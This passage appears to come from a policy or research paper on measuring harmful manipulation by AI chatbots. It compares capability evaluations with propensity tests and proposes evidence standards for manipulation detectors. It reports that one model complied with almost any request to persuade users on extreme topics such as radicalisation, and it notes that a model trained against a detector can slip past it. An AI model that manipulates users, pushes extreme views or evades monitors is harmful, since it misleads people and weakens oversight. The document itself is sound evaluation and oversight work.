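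A count of manipulative cues can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold for harmful manipulation, because it doesn't measure how much people would have changed their minds without AI. Google DeepMind explains in its Gemini 3 Pro safety report that its framework focuses on outcome harms because the framework is about capabilities. It found that the model influenced people more than the non-AI baseline did but didn't reach the alert threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation against the critical level and includes independent external testing.

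Other evaluations measure only propensity. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, tested whether models, when asked, would try to persuade users on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. This doesn't conflict with Google's results, because a model can be more willing to persuade without being better at it. The test is useful even without evidence about efficacy, because a developer that wants its model to refuse such requests only needs to know whether it does.

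Google's approach also has a gap, because a model could make clumsy guilt appeals in millions of conversations and stay far below a threshold for severe harm. A developer that cares about process harm should therefore track propensity as well.

### Standards for four uses

How much evidence a detector needs depends on what could go wrong if its score is misleading. The table lists a proposed standard for each of four common uses.

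| Use | Evidence needed | Costly error | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding conversations to review** | Flagged conversations contain more of what reviewers are looking for than random ones, and a sample of unflagged ones shows how much the detector misses | Overlooking people who need help | Every few months, and after a change to the chatbot or its users |
| **Comparing model versions** | Changes in flags predict changes in the outcome across many versions doing the same task | Choosing the more harmful version | For a new task or model family, and after training against the detector |
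| **Deciding a release** | Experiments measure this model's effects on people in high-stakes domains | Releasing a model that harms many people | For every major model, and after changes that could make it more persuasive |
| **Proving harm to a regulator** | Evidence links the technique to changed decisions and to actual or likely harm | Penalising a company wrongly, or losing a sound case | For each case, using the version that people actually encountered |

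A detector can be useful for review even if its correlation with harm is tiny. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations end in serious harm, and the detector flags 2,000 conversations, including 10 of the harmful ones. The correlation is 0.018, but reviewers who read flagged conversations find one harmful case in every 200, compared with one in every 1,000 if they read at random. The team would still be wrong to treat the other 98,000 conversations as safe, because they contain 90 of the 100 harmful cases. If reviewers are looking for attempts at manipulation rather than harm, the team can validate the detector against accurate labels of those attempts and doesn't need an outcome study.

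For comparing versions, IQWiG's cut-off of 0.85 is a sensible starting point, but a company can accept a lower one when mistakes do little harm. It might use a detector with a correlation of 0.5 to narrow 20 prompts to five and then test those on people. It should add one or two prompts with low flag scores but unusually high sales, since these are the most likely to be increasing sales in ways the detector misses.

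An unexpected rise in detector flags is a good reason to delay a release and investigate, because the developer loses only some time if it is a false alarm. But a low score shouldn't substitute for an experiment with human participants, especially if the developer trained the model against the detector. For a minor update, a developer might reasonably rely on earlier experiments if they covered similar models and tasks.

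A regulator needs evidence about a particular system, and under the EU AI Act a detector's flag supports only part of the case. The best evidence would be a randomised comparison of the chatbot with and without the flagged technique, along with records of what its users lost. The company may have replaced the chatbot by the time a case begins, so investigators should ask the company early to preserve the model version, system prompt and conversation logs.
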